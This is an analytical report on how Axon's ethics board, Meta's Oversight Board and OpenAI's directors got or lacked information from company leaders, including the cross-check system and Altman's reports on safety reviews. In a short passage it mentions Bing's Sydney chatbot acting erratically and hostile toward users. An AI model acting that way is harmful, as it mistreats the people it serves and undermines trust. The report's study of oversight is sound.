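Axon's press release said that development had formally begun, gave a date for each stage, and named a partner that was already working on the remote controls. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) reproduces a tweet in which Smith said that Axon was "officially beginning development". A reader on 2 June would reasonably have thought that the company had decided to go ahead with the drone.

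The complaint about process holds even if Smith only wanted a debate, because Axon could have consulted the board first and started the public discussion a few weeks later. By Axon's own timetable the full system was two years away, so a short delay would have made little difference. Friedman made this point in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, asking "What's the emergency?" and describing the public dialogue as a way of "jumping over the head of the board".

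Axon could have made a better argument from the wording of its promise to discuss products with the board before launching them, since in June 2022 it had nothing to launch. But the promise also applied when Axon was "considering" a risky technology, and it was clearly considering one. Axon might reply that it had met this requirement too, by consulting the board on Taser drones for a year. That is true of the police drone, but the argument is much weaker for drones in schools, where the cameras, the operators and the people at risk would all have been different.

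Smith also explained on Reddit why the board had no power to stop him. He wrote that Axon had deliberately filled it with people sceptical of the police, and that if it had governing rights, the company would have to balance it with more members favourable to the police. This is a reasonable case against giving the board a veto. Abd-Almageed wanted it to have one, and told WIRED that companies should not develop products their ethics boards call problematic. But the resignation statement did not demand a veto. The nine wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only", and complained that Axon had rushed ahead without taking their advice on the new plan.

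In his statement on the pause, Smith said he regretted that some members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions, though he could have heard those questions before 2 June.

### The council that replaced the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new panel of academics and community leaders, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The reporters found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon would not make its members available for interviews. The old board's reports and references to the board seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website.

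Axon has since published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The council also helps train product managers. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council gives its views on "a limited number of early stage products per year". The old board had not reviewed everything either, because it lacked the time. But the earlier principles had tied consultation to a product's ethical risks, whereas a limit on numbers does not ensure that the council sees the riskiest products.

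The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, proposed that the company abandon the Taser drones. It complained that Axon had announced them without meaningful input from the ethics board, a separate coalition of community advisers or its own vice president of community impact. It also objected that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council. Axon defended the project, estimating that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked for it.

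Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. At a company conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone makers. In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots, some of which could already make a noise as loud as a rifle to distract people. Axon said it had no Taser drone for sale and was still exploring the concept. When The Markup asked whether the new council was advising on the concept, Axon did not answer directly.

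Face recognition returned in December 2025, when the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers in the Canadian city would try out Axon's face-recognition body cameras. The force would be the first in the world to do so. This time Axon did refer to an outside panel. Its *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition* says that the company was proceeding "with insights from" the council. That suggests some consultation, but Axon's wording doesn't show when it took place or whether the council supported the trial. In 2019, by contrast, the old board published its advice and its reasons.

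Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He had drawn a similar distinction over the school drones. A promise that applies only before a launch would not cover a field trial, even one in which officers point the cameras at the public. The Edmonton police also had not secured approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

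It is less clear whether any outside panel reviewed Draft One, Axon's software for writing police reports from body-camera recordings. Axon (2025) says that it worked closely with the council on a Responsible Innovation Framework, introduced in 2024 as a common standard for its product teams. The council may have influenced Draft One through that framework without examining the product itself.

In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). Axon built it partly to run AI features it has not yet developed. If the council reviews only a few products a year, at an early stage, it might never see a feature that Axon adds to cameras officers are already wearing.

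## Meta's Oversight Board and its right to ask questions, 2020 to 2026

Axon's advisers depended on the company to tell them what it was planning. Meta's Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews which posts the company removes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It can also send the company written questions, and it has published counts of how many Meta answered.

The board took its first cases in October 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money it has already paid in. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, unlike the opinions of DeepMind's reviewers or Axon's ethics board. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days. Some concern AI, and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits one, from a case about an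 altered video of Joe Biden, with leading Meta to start labeling AI-generated and AI-altered content in May 2024.

### What Meta must provide and may refuse

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets it request information that is "reasonably required" for its deliberations. The power covers "content properly brought to the board for review", so its questions normally have to concern a case. The board chooses cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, which gives it some freedom over what to ask about. In 2024 it had 558,235 submissions to choose from and issued 65 decisions. Meta can also request a policy advisory opinion, which is non-binding advice on a general policy. The board can question the company while preparing one but cannot start one on its own.

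Five members of the Oversight Board usually hear a case. Under the board's June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta has to give them the post, its location, basic information about the person who posted or reported it, how Meta has handled it and the reasons for the final decision. The members can then ask for more, such as how many people saw the post. Meta may decline if it determines that they do not reasonably need the information, if providing it is not technically feasible, if lawyer-client privilege covers it, or if there are legal, privacy, safety or data-protection concerns.

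Meta therefore decides whether a question is relevant, and the clause provides no appeal. But Meta can't easily narrow the board's rights. It can amend this part of the bylaws only with the consent of the managers of the company that runs the board, and to remove an existing power it also needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members.

These provisions let the board request information but do not require Meta to volunteer it. The closest to such a requirement is a line in the bylaws committing Meta to provide staff for "communicating product and engineering developments to the board". That line sets no deadline, does not define "developments" and does not cover policy changes.

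### Cross-check

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision and advise it on how to treat the accounts of political leaders. Neither the referral nor the first case file mentioned that Facebook had a separate system, cross-check, for moderating prominent accounts. When a post from one of these accounts appeared to break the rules, Facebook sent it for an additional internal review.

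The board learned of cross-check's role by asking whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. According to the Oversight Board's *Transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Facebook replied that it applied cross-check to some "high profile" accounts to reduce mistakes, and that the same rules still applied to everyone. It linked to an article about the system that it had published in 2018 in response to an earlier leak. Cross-check was therefore already public, and the board discussed it in its May 2021 ruling on Trump.

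That ruling recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and report how often the system produced errors compared with ordinary moderation. Facebook said it was "implementing fully" the request for an explanation, then published one that gave no meaningful criteria. It declined to report error rates, saying its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

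In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing leaked internal documents, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to the newspaper, a 2019 internal review had found that up to 90% of reports about posts in the system went unexamined. That month the Oversight Board announced in *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency* that it had asked the company to clarify its earlier answers.

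Facebook briefed the board on 22 September. It said that cross-check moderators completed fewer than 10,000 reviews a day on average and were then reviewing 84% of the posts initially reported as violations. It said the 90% figure came from an analysis of anecdotal cases that did not meet its usual standards. Facebook denied exempting anyone from its rules. It admitted that it should not have written "small number of decisions", but said the number seemed small to teams that handled millions of decisions a day.

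The arithmetic in that defence is fair, since 10,000 is less than 1% of several million. But the number of completed reviews is a poor measure of the system's size, partly because it falls when moderators fail to reach posts. Facebook had not told the board that some of the posts it sent for a second look never got one and stayed up. The company put the share at 16%. The board thought this could amount to an exemption in practice, or at least delay the removal of dangerous content.

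In October the Oversight Board (2021) concluded that the Facebook team responsible for answering it had "not been fully forthcoming". It called the omission from the Trump referral "not acceptable". It did not say whether the team had known the figures in the leaked documents, so the team may have withheld them or never received them.

The board also acknowledged that it had never directly asked how big cross-check was. It could easily have asked, since it knew the system's name and purpose months before the newspaper reports. But Facebook had described cross-check as a modest safeguard against mistakes, which gave the board little reason to ask for more detail. The board learned only later that Facebook was adding users to cross-check when the board took up their appeals.

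Facebook had announced on 28 September that it would request an advisory opinion on cross-check, and the board accepted the request in October, when it published its conclusions. By then Facebook had also agreed to hand over the documents behind the *Journal*'s reporting and to volunteer more of the context in future cases. In The Star's *Meta Oversight Board left waiting for answers on celebrity rules* (2022), Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a co-chair and former prime minister of Denmark, said that the company still had not explained how famous people got protection that others lacked.

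The board published its opinion at the end of 2022, with 32 recommendations. It judged that Meta had "ultimately disclosed significant information" about the system, though the board had some difficulty getting it. Meta agreed to give journalists, human-rights defenders and others more protection from mistaken removals, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022*. The board probably would not have got this far without the leak, from which it learned what to ask for.

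### What the answer rate measures

The Oversight Board's first count covered decisions published up to June 2021. Its *Q4 2022 transparency report* gives a later count, with a separate one for the cross-check opinion.

| Decisions published | Questions | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, to June 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 14 (9%) |
| Cases, October to December 2022 | 101 | 90 (89%) | 6 (6%) | 5 (5%) |
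| Cross-check opinion, 2022 | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 (15%) | 5 (7%) |

Neither the 2024 annual report nor the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) has a comparable figure.

These are good rates, but the earliest comes from the period when the board knew least about cross-check. Facebook could have answered all 156 questions in full without revealing the size of the system, because the board didn't ask for it in any of them. The count also doesn't show whether an answer left something out. The board classified the answers using what it knew at the time, and it only learned how incomplete the reply about cross-check had been when someone leaked the documents.

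The percentages also give every question the same weight. In the Trump case, Facebook refused to say whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension. In a 2022 case about a British drill music video, Meta answered 23 of 26 questions but would not provide the requests it had received from London's Metropolitan Police, which were central to the case. The board criticised Meta's dealings with governments as haphazard and opaque. Meta also withheld its human-rights impact assessment for India, citing security risks. It was unable to answer when asked what share of user reports in its sub-Saharan Africa market it closed without review.

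Some of these refusals may have been justified, and the bylaws allow them. But even a few refusals can keep an overseer from learning much of what it most needs to know.

The board's questions have also led Meta to find mistakes it had missed, a benefit that the answer rate doesn't measure. When the board shortlists a case, it asks Meta to confirm that the case is eligible, and Meta often rechecks its original decision at the same time. By June 2021 Facebook had found 38 mistakes this way and acted on 35 of them; users had already deleted the other three posts. In 2022 Meta reversed itself in 32 of 50 shortlisted cases.

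Meta seems to have partly kept its promise to volunteer context. At the end of 2022 the board reported that the company was sharing more about how it escalated difficult posts, ranked countries and dealt with police. Meta still made these disclosures in connection with cases, and one advisory opinion, that the board had already taken up.

The board has other sources, including public comments and outside experts. In the drill music case, it waited for the police to answer a freedom of information request. Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* reports that Meta does not always readily share the internal data needed to show whether it has carried out recommendations, so the board's staff sometimes use research tools such as the Meta Content Library. They used the library to measure a 19.5% rise in daily posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", after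 Meta relaxed its restrictions on the term. But Meta runs the library, and a tool for studying posts would not have shown who was enrolled in cross-check.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations had checked posts for misinformation. Users would write corrective notes instead. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech and moved away from most proactive moderation. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* says Zuckerberg reportedly pushed for the changes himself after meeting President-elect Trump.

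It is unclear whether Meta told the board about the changes before introducing them. According to Tech Edition (2025), the board complained on 11 June that Meta had broken with its usual process and made the changes without proper consultation. The board therefore probably had no real chance to influence them, though Meta could have given it a last-minute warning. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that in April the board said the decision to replace the fact-checkers was made "hastily", so it may have criticised the changes more than once.

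The board's right to ask questions was of little use here. It applies to posts under review and to advisory opinions that Meta has requested. Nobody could appeal a policy that Meta had not yet announced, and the charter and bylaws do not require Meta to seek an advisory opinion before it changes its rules. If Zuckerberg made the decision with only a few colleagues, the employees who normally answer the board may not have known about it either.

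The board asked Meta to assess how the looser rules affected vulnerable groups, publish the findings and report back every six months. Regular reports would give the board something closer to a briefing, but only on the effects of a decision Meta had already made. Meta later requested an advisory opinion on Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, according to its own review, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). As with cross-check, the request came after the policy had become a public controversy.

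### The board's position in 2026

The board's formal role has grown a little. Under the June 2025 bylaws, its co-chairs help manage the company that runs it. Meta has since given the board a part in reviewing disabled accounts, which adds to the subjects it can ask about.

The board's finances have become less secure. Meta committed $130 million in 2019, $150 million in 2022 and $30 million in 2024. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. In late May, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, by co-chair Carozza, announced that Meta would fund the board through 2028 and had renewed its commitment to answer questions about the cases it refers and to consult the board on broad policy issues.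 Engadget later reported that Meta had paid only half of the money for 2028 while the two sides discussed the board's future, but a Meta spokesperson told the site that "nothing has changed".

There is no evidence that the cuts have made the board's questions less demanding. But the board now has to negotiate its budget with Meta, the company it questions, and the irrevocable trust protects only the money Meta has already paid into it.

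In December 2025 the board said it would look more closely at "the responsible deployment of AI tools and products", as quoted in Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025). Its powers are not well suited to this. An AI-generated video on Instagram can become a case, and the board can then ask how Meta labels such videos. But no one can appeal a decision to release a new chatbot, because it is not a post, and the bylaws put private messages outside the board's reach. The board would learn about a chatbot before its release only if Meta asked for its advice or honoured the line in the bylaws about product developments.

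## What OpenAI's directors were not told, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and inspect its records, powers that the outside panels at DeepMind, Axon and Meta lacked. Yet former directors say they learned from an employee that a safety review had been skipped, and found out that Altman owned an investment fund when people at a dinner asked one of them about it.

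Most of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk argued that the company's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, watched excerpts from several witnesses' depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before a trial. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with Altman, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

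### A board that depended on its chief executive

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent owed their duty to its mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes McCauley as saying that the directors came to doubt whether what they heard allowed them to make decisions "in an informed way".

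A board like OpenAI's learns less from outside sources than most boards do. Directors of an ordinary company can learn a lot from sales, the share price and investors' complaints. OpenAI's directors could not have learned from these whether a new model had gone through its safety review, and investors who wanted faster releases would have had little reason to complain if it hadn't.

In *OpenAI #12*, a blog post about the board's conflict with Altman, Zvi counts nine directors at first, three of whom left and were not replaced. Three of the remaining six ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and McCauley, had careers elsewhere. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk's companies, had been a director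 since 2020. Altman called her on 25 February 2023 and told her to leave the board, according to an index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face.

Executives did share some information with these outside directors. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* includes excerpts from Toner's deposition, in which she recalls a demonstration of GPT-4 to the board in summer 2022, months before its release. She thought D'Angelo took the job more seriously afterwards because the technology seemed to be advancing.

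Altman also told the directors about at least one questionable plan early enough for them to stop it. According to Toner, he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo said it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024 Toner told The TED AI Show podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). In a video deposition that jurors heard on 6 May 2026, she said that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field) quotes her conclusion that Altman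 "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She offered the launch as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

Zilis testified in person the same day. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication with the directors, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) says the directors were concerned while the company was preparing the release. That is probably a misreading, since directors who learned of the launch from Twitter could only have complained afterwards. Zilis also can't have meant literally every director, because Altman and Brockman were on the board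 too.

There are reasons to treat her testimony with care. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition. One of OpenAI's lawyers remarked sarcastically that her "long-lost memories" had come back. But Zilis also considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message on the day he was dismissed.

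McCauley, like Zilis, confirmed under oath that Altman had not informed the board before the release. In all, three former directors have given sworn testimony that they had no advance notice. Brockman and Sutskever could also have told them, since both sat on the board and almost certainly knew that the launch was coming.

OpenAI's defenders say nobody expected the launch of ChatGPT to matter. Staff reportedly thought of it as a "low-key research preview". Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, has pointed out that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available to outside developers since March 2022. On this view, ChatGPT was a free chat window on an existing product, and a busy chief executive might not have thought it worth telling the directors about.

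This account of why Altman said nothing is plausible. How far it excuses him depends partly on what else he was telling the board that autumn. Leaving out ChatGPT was odd if the directors regularly heard about smaller projects, but much less so if they met a few times a year to go over budgets and strategy. Either way, the judgment that the launch was minor proved badly wrong, since the "low-key" preview set off a worldwide AI boom.

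The directors learned of the launch late and secondhand, which mattered mainly as a precedent. Developers had been using the underlying model for eight months, so the launch probably exposed the public to little that was technically new, although it reached far more people. The directors objected that the company had released an AI product to the whole public without telling them, even though the board existed to supervise its use of AI.

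### The Deployment Safety Board

Three other disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft were to review risky models before releasing them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used its models in products such as the search engine Bing. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, so the directors needed someone to tell them whether it had done its job.

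News reports often confuse the three disputes. Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider article, says Altman misquoted the company's lawyers about GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India", which merges two incidents about a year apart. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* says Toner complained that the board did not know in advance about "ChatGPT-4". She probably meant ChatGPT, since the directors had seen GPT-4 months before its release.

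The lawyer who questioned McCauley in her deposition asked separately about Altman's claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India, and his claim that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. McCauley agreed that each incident contributed to the board's decision to dismiss him. Her answers are good evidence that the directors held all three incidents against Altman, but, as Heath reproduces them, they are mostly a word or two long and add little about what happened in each.

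### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, based this account on insiders and published it in 2025 in an excerpt from a forthcoming book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it.

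This episode is the clearest example of a false report to the board, because Altman made a specific statement about a safety check and it was wrong. McCauley's sworn answer supports the claim that Altman made the statement. The public evidence that two approvals were missing comes from Toner, and the safety board's own records would be better evidence.

It is less clear whether Altman knew that his statement was false. He may have been badly informed himself. On 30 September 2022 Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had written him a list of complaints about his management, which Field quotes from in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She wrote that Altman often told her that work was going too slowly while also saying that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come directly to her for information when he was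 unsure. Her list was about projects and staff, not safety approvals, so it makes an honest mistake more plausible but doesn't show that he made one. Even if he did, he would have assured the directors, without checking, that two approvals existed.

It is hard to say how dangerous the two unapproved enhancements were, because the reviewers may have objected to them or may simply not have finished reviewing them. Either way, a director who believed Altman would have had no reason to ask about the remaining risks, since the safety board had supposedly dealt with them.

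### Microsoft's test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a version of Bing in India that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, described the test to the New York Times, whose article the NZ Herald carried. He was repeating what others had told him. A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed the account, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the test again in The New Yorker in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft has since admitted testing GPT-4 on Bing in India.

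McCauley reportedly learned of the test by chance, when an employee told her about it after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which draws on Hagey, gives this account without naming the director, but Madhyamam identifies her as McCauley. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's "failure to disclose" the test was one of the board's reasons for removing him. Toner testified that she too had learned of a Microsoft release that lacked the safety board's approval.

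Microsoft, not Altman, released the model. Zvi writes that Altman "allowed" the test, but the testimony is only that he didn't tell the directors about it. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against going ahead, which fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing the unreleased model into Bing (summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*).

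One director learned of the test secondhand. Whether Altman concealed it depends on what he knew at the time of the board meeting. Madhyamam, summarizing the New Yorker article, reports that OpenAI advised against the test but also that nobody told the company's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if Microsoft heard the objection and then went ahead without telling anyone senior. At least one OpenAI employee knew by the time of the board meeting, but that does not prove that Altman did. If he knew, he withheld a serious breach from the directors; if he didn't, both OpenAI's internal reporting and Microsoft's reporting to OpenAI had failed.

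The Deployment Safety Board may not have been told about the test either. Kokotajlo said its members learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Shaw, by contrast, said that an earlier version of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release, which he placed in early 2023. Shaw was wrong about India, but his mention of an earlier board gives reason to ask how formal the review process was in 2022, and therefore exactly which rule Microsoft broke.

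Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for very advanced AI, testified that the model in India was not a huge risk in itself, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Campbell criticized OpenAI's growing focus on products, which makes her concession about the risk more credible than it would be from a company spokesperson.

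Zvi takes the danger more seriously. Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for erratic and hostile conversations. Transcripts spread online and later AI models learned from them, so Zvi argues that releasing Sydney may have permanently affected later systems. That is possible but hard to measure, and most of the transcripts came from the wider release that followed the Indian test. Campbell's view seems closer to the truth. Still, the Indian test differs from the other episodes because real users were talking to an unreleased model, apparently without knowing it and without the review that was supposed to come first.

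### GPT-4 Turbo

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, in November 2023, Altman told Murati that the company's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, denied having said so.

The evidence for this exchange is better than for the other two safety disputes. Sutskever had collected screenshots from Murati's Slack account, and McCauley testified that the directors had seen screenshots "to that effect". Murati also answered "no" in her deposition when lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal advice, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had opposed Altman's dismissal and wanted him back, so she had no obvious interest in defending the board's decision, though she has since founded a rival company.

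Screenshots can show what Altman wrote, and Kwon could say what advice he gave, but neither can establish whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. Murati answered "no" under oath, but on that question her answer is an opinion.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without one, according to Piedmont Exedra. TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, says Murati testified that she checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Both accounts can be right only if the review took place after the launch or covered only part of the release. TokenFeed is a weak source, but Murati ran the technical side of the company, so she was better placed than Toner to know what the reviewers had seen.

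Accounts also differ on whom Altman misinformed. According to Hagey's reporting and Murati's deposition, he told Murati that the model did not need a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that he told the directors this. If he told only Murati, he made a false report inside the company, and the directors eventually got accurate information about it from colleagues who had kept records. It would then have damaged their trust in Altman without directly misleading them.

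The episode mattered more as a precedent than as a danger. GPT-4 had been on the market for months, and even Zvi, one of Altman's harsher critics, thinks skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision. He objects to the false statement about the lawyer. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a required review and falsely told others that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was asked to assume that Musk's lawyers had the facts right, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who paid him. If the chief executive can decide alone which models are safe enough to skip a review, the review no longer limits the chief executive.

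### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in young AI companies. Altman owned the fund, which had $175 million, but the directors assumed that OpenAI owned it.

Toner said in her deposition that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He couldn't tell them, so he emailed the board, including Altman, to ask. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that the fund belonged to Altman.

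The directors worried about fairness to investors. OpenAI was giving its name and its engineers' time to companies in the fund's portfolio, and the profits might never reach the people who had invested in OpenAI. The directors also worried about Altman's position on the board. He had no shares in OpenAI and served as a supposedly independent director. Toner said in 2024 that he had "constantly" claimed to be independent, with no financial interest in the company, while he owned the fund.

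According to Hagey's reporting, as relayed by Zvi, Altman said the arrangement was temporary and existed for tax reasons. He may well have owned the fund only on paper, with no right to the profits. In that case he could honestly have believed that he had no financial interest to declare, and Toner's description of the fund as a "financial stake" would be too strong. But his explanation covers only why he owned the fund, not why he left the directors to assume that OpenAI did. An arrangement made for innocent tax reasons would have been easy to disclose.

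OpenAI's directors lacked the facts they needed to object to the Startup Fund, but they did hear about other conflicts of interest. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and OpenAI considered a large deal to buy energy from it. Zilis testified that the two men disclosed their interests and did not vote. She disliked the deal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", and she had the facts she needed to object to it.

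Altman's ownership of the fund is well established. The public account of the dinner and the emails after it rests on Toner's sworn recollection, which the emails themselves could confirm. The failure was not telling the directors, who found out secondhand. The fund mattered to them because they relied on Altman's independence when he voted and advised them on everything else, including safety. Nobody has suggested that the fund made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

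### Whether the board could judge OpenAI's safety processes

Toner's most serious accusation is broader than any of these episodes. She said on the podcast in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. In her deposition she added that he had not given them candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products.

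The public examples support part of this. The three enhancements are a clear case of directors being given wrong information directly about a safety process. The India case was an omission, and Altman may have made the GPT-4 Turbo claim only to Murati. Toner has said she can't share every example, so there may be others. For now, the evidence for "several times" is largely her word, backed by McCauley's testimony that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

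"Basically impossible" is also a little strong, since Toner did find out the truth about the enhancements. But the directors made other discoveries by chance. An employee happened to speak to McCauley about India, and D'Angelo went to a dinner where people asked about the fund. The directors could not tell how many similar facts they had not learned, and after a few such discoveries they had reason to doubt even accurate reports.

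Even accurate reports would have told the directors less than they might have hoped. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no settled way to test whether one is safe, and said the Deployment Safety Board's procedures had only become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* is a first-hand account by one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release. Its author counted about 30 testers, only half of them engaged, and thought most had little skill at exposing a model's weaknesses. This was one person's impression of a separate exercise, and the safety board may have been more thorough. But directors needed to know how demanding a model's review was, as well as whether it had taken place.

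Altman has answered the accusations mostly in general terms. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's podcast interview. When Musk's lawyer pressed him in court on 12 May 2026 about claims that he had repeatedly lied to colleagues, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Toner said Altman had an innocuous explanation for each incident when it came up. Some of those explanations may have been true, and the research preview and the tax arrangement are both believable.

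In November 2023 the directors said they had no dispute with Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, according to TIME's *2023 CEO of the Year* (2023). Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed Altman over a "specific disagreement on safety", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. These statements are consistent with Toner's account, because directors who could not rely on what they heard about a safety review had no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with its result. The statements therefore do not show that safety had nothing to do with the conflict, as readers have sometimes concluded.

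## How OpenAI's board gathered evidence and dismissed its chief executive

By autumn 2023 the three OpenAI directors who did not work for the company, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had discovered, mostly by luck, several things that Altman had not told them. Then two of his most senior colleagues began to confide in them. On 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed him. On 21 November it agreed to take him back.

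### Sutskever's memo

Toner says the process began when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with serious concerns about Altman. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quote her as saying that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause.

Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in testimony posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left, he talked to the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

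Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a second memo, about Brockman.

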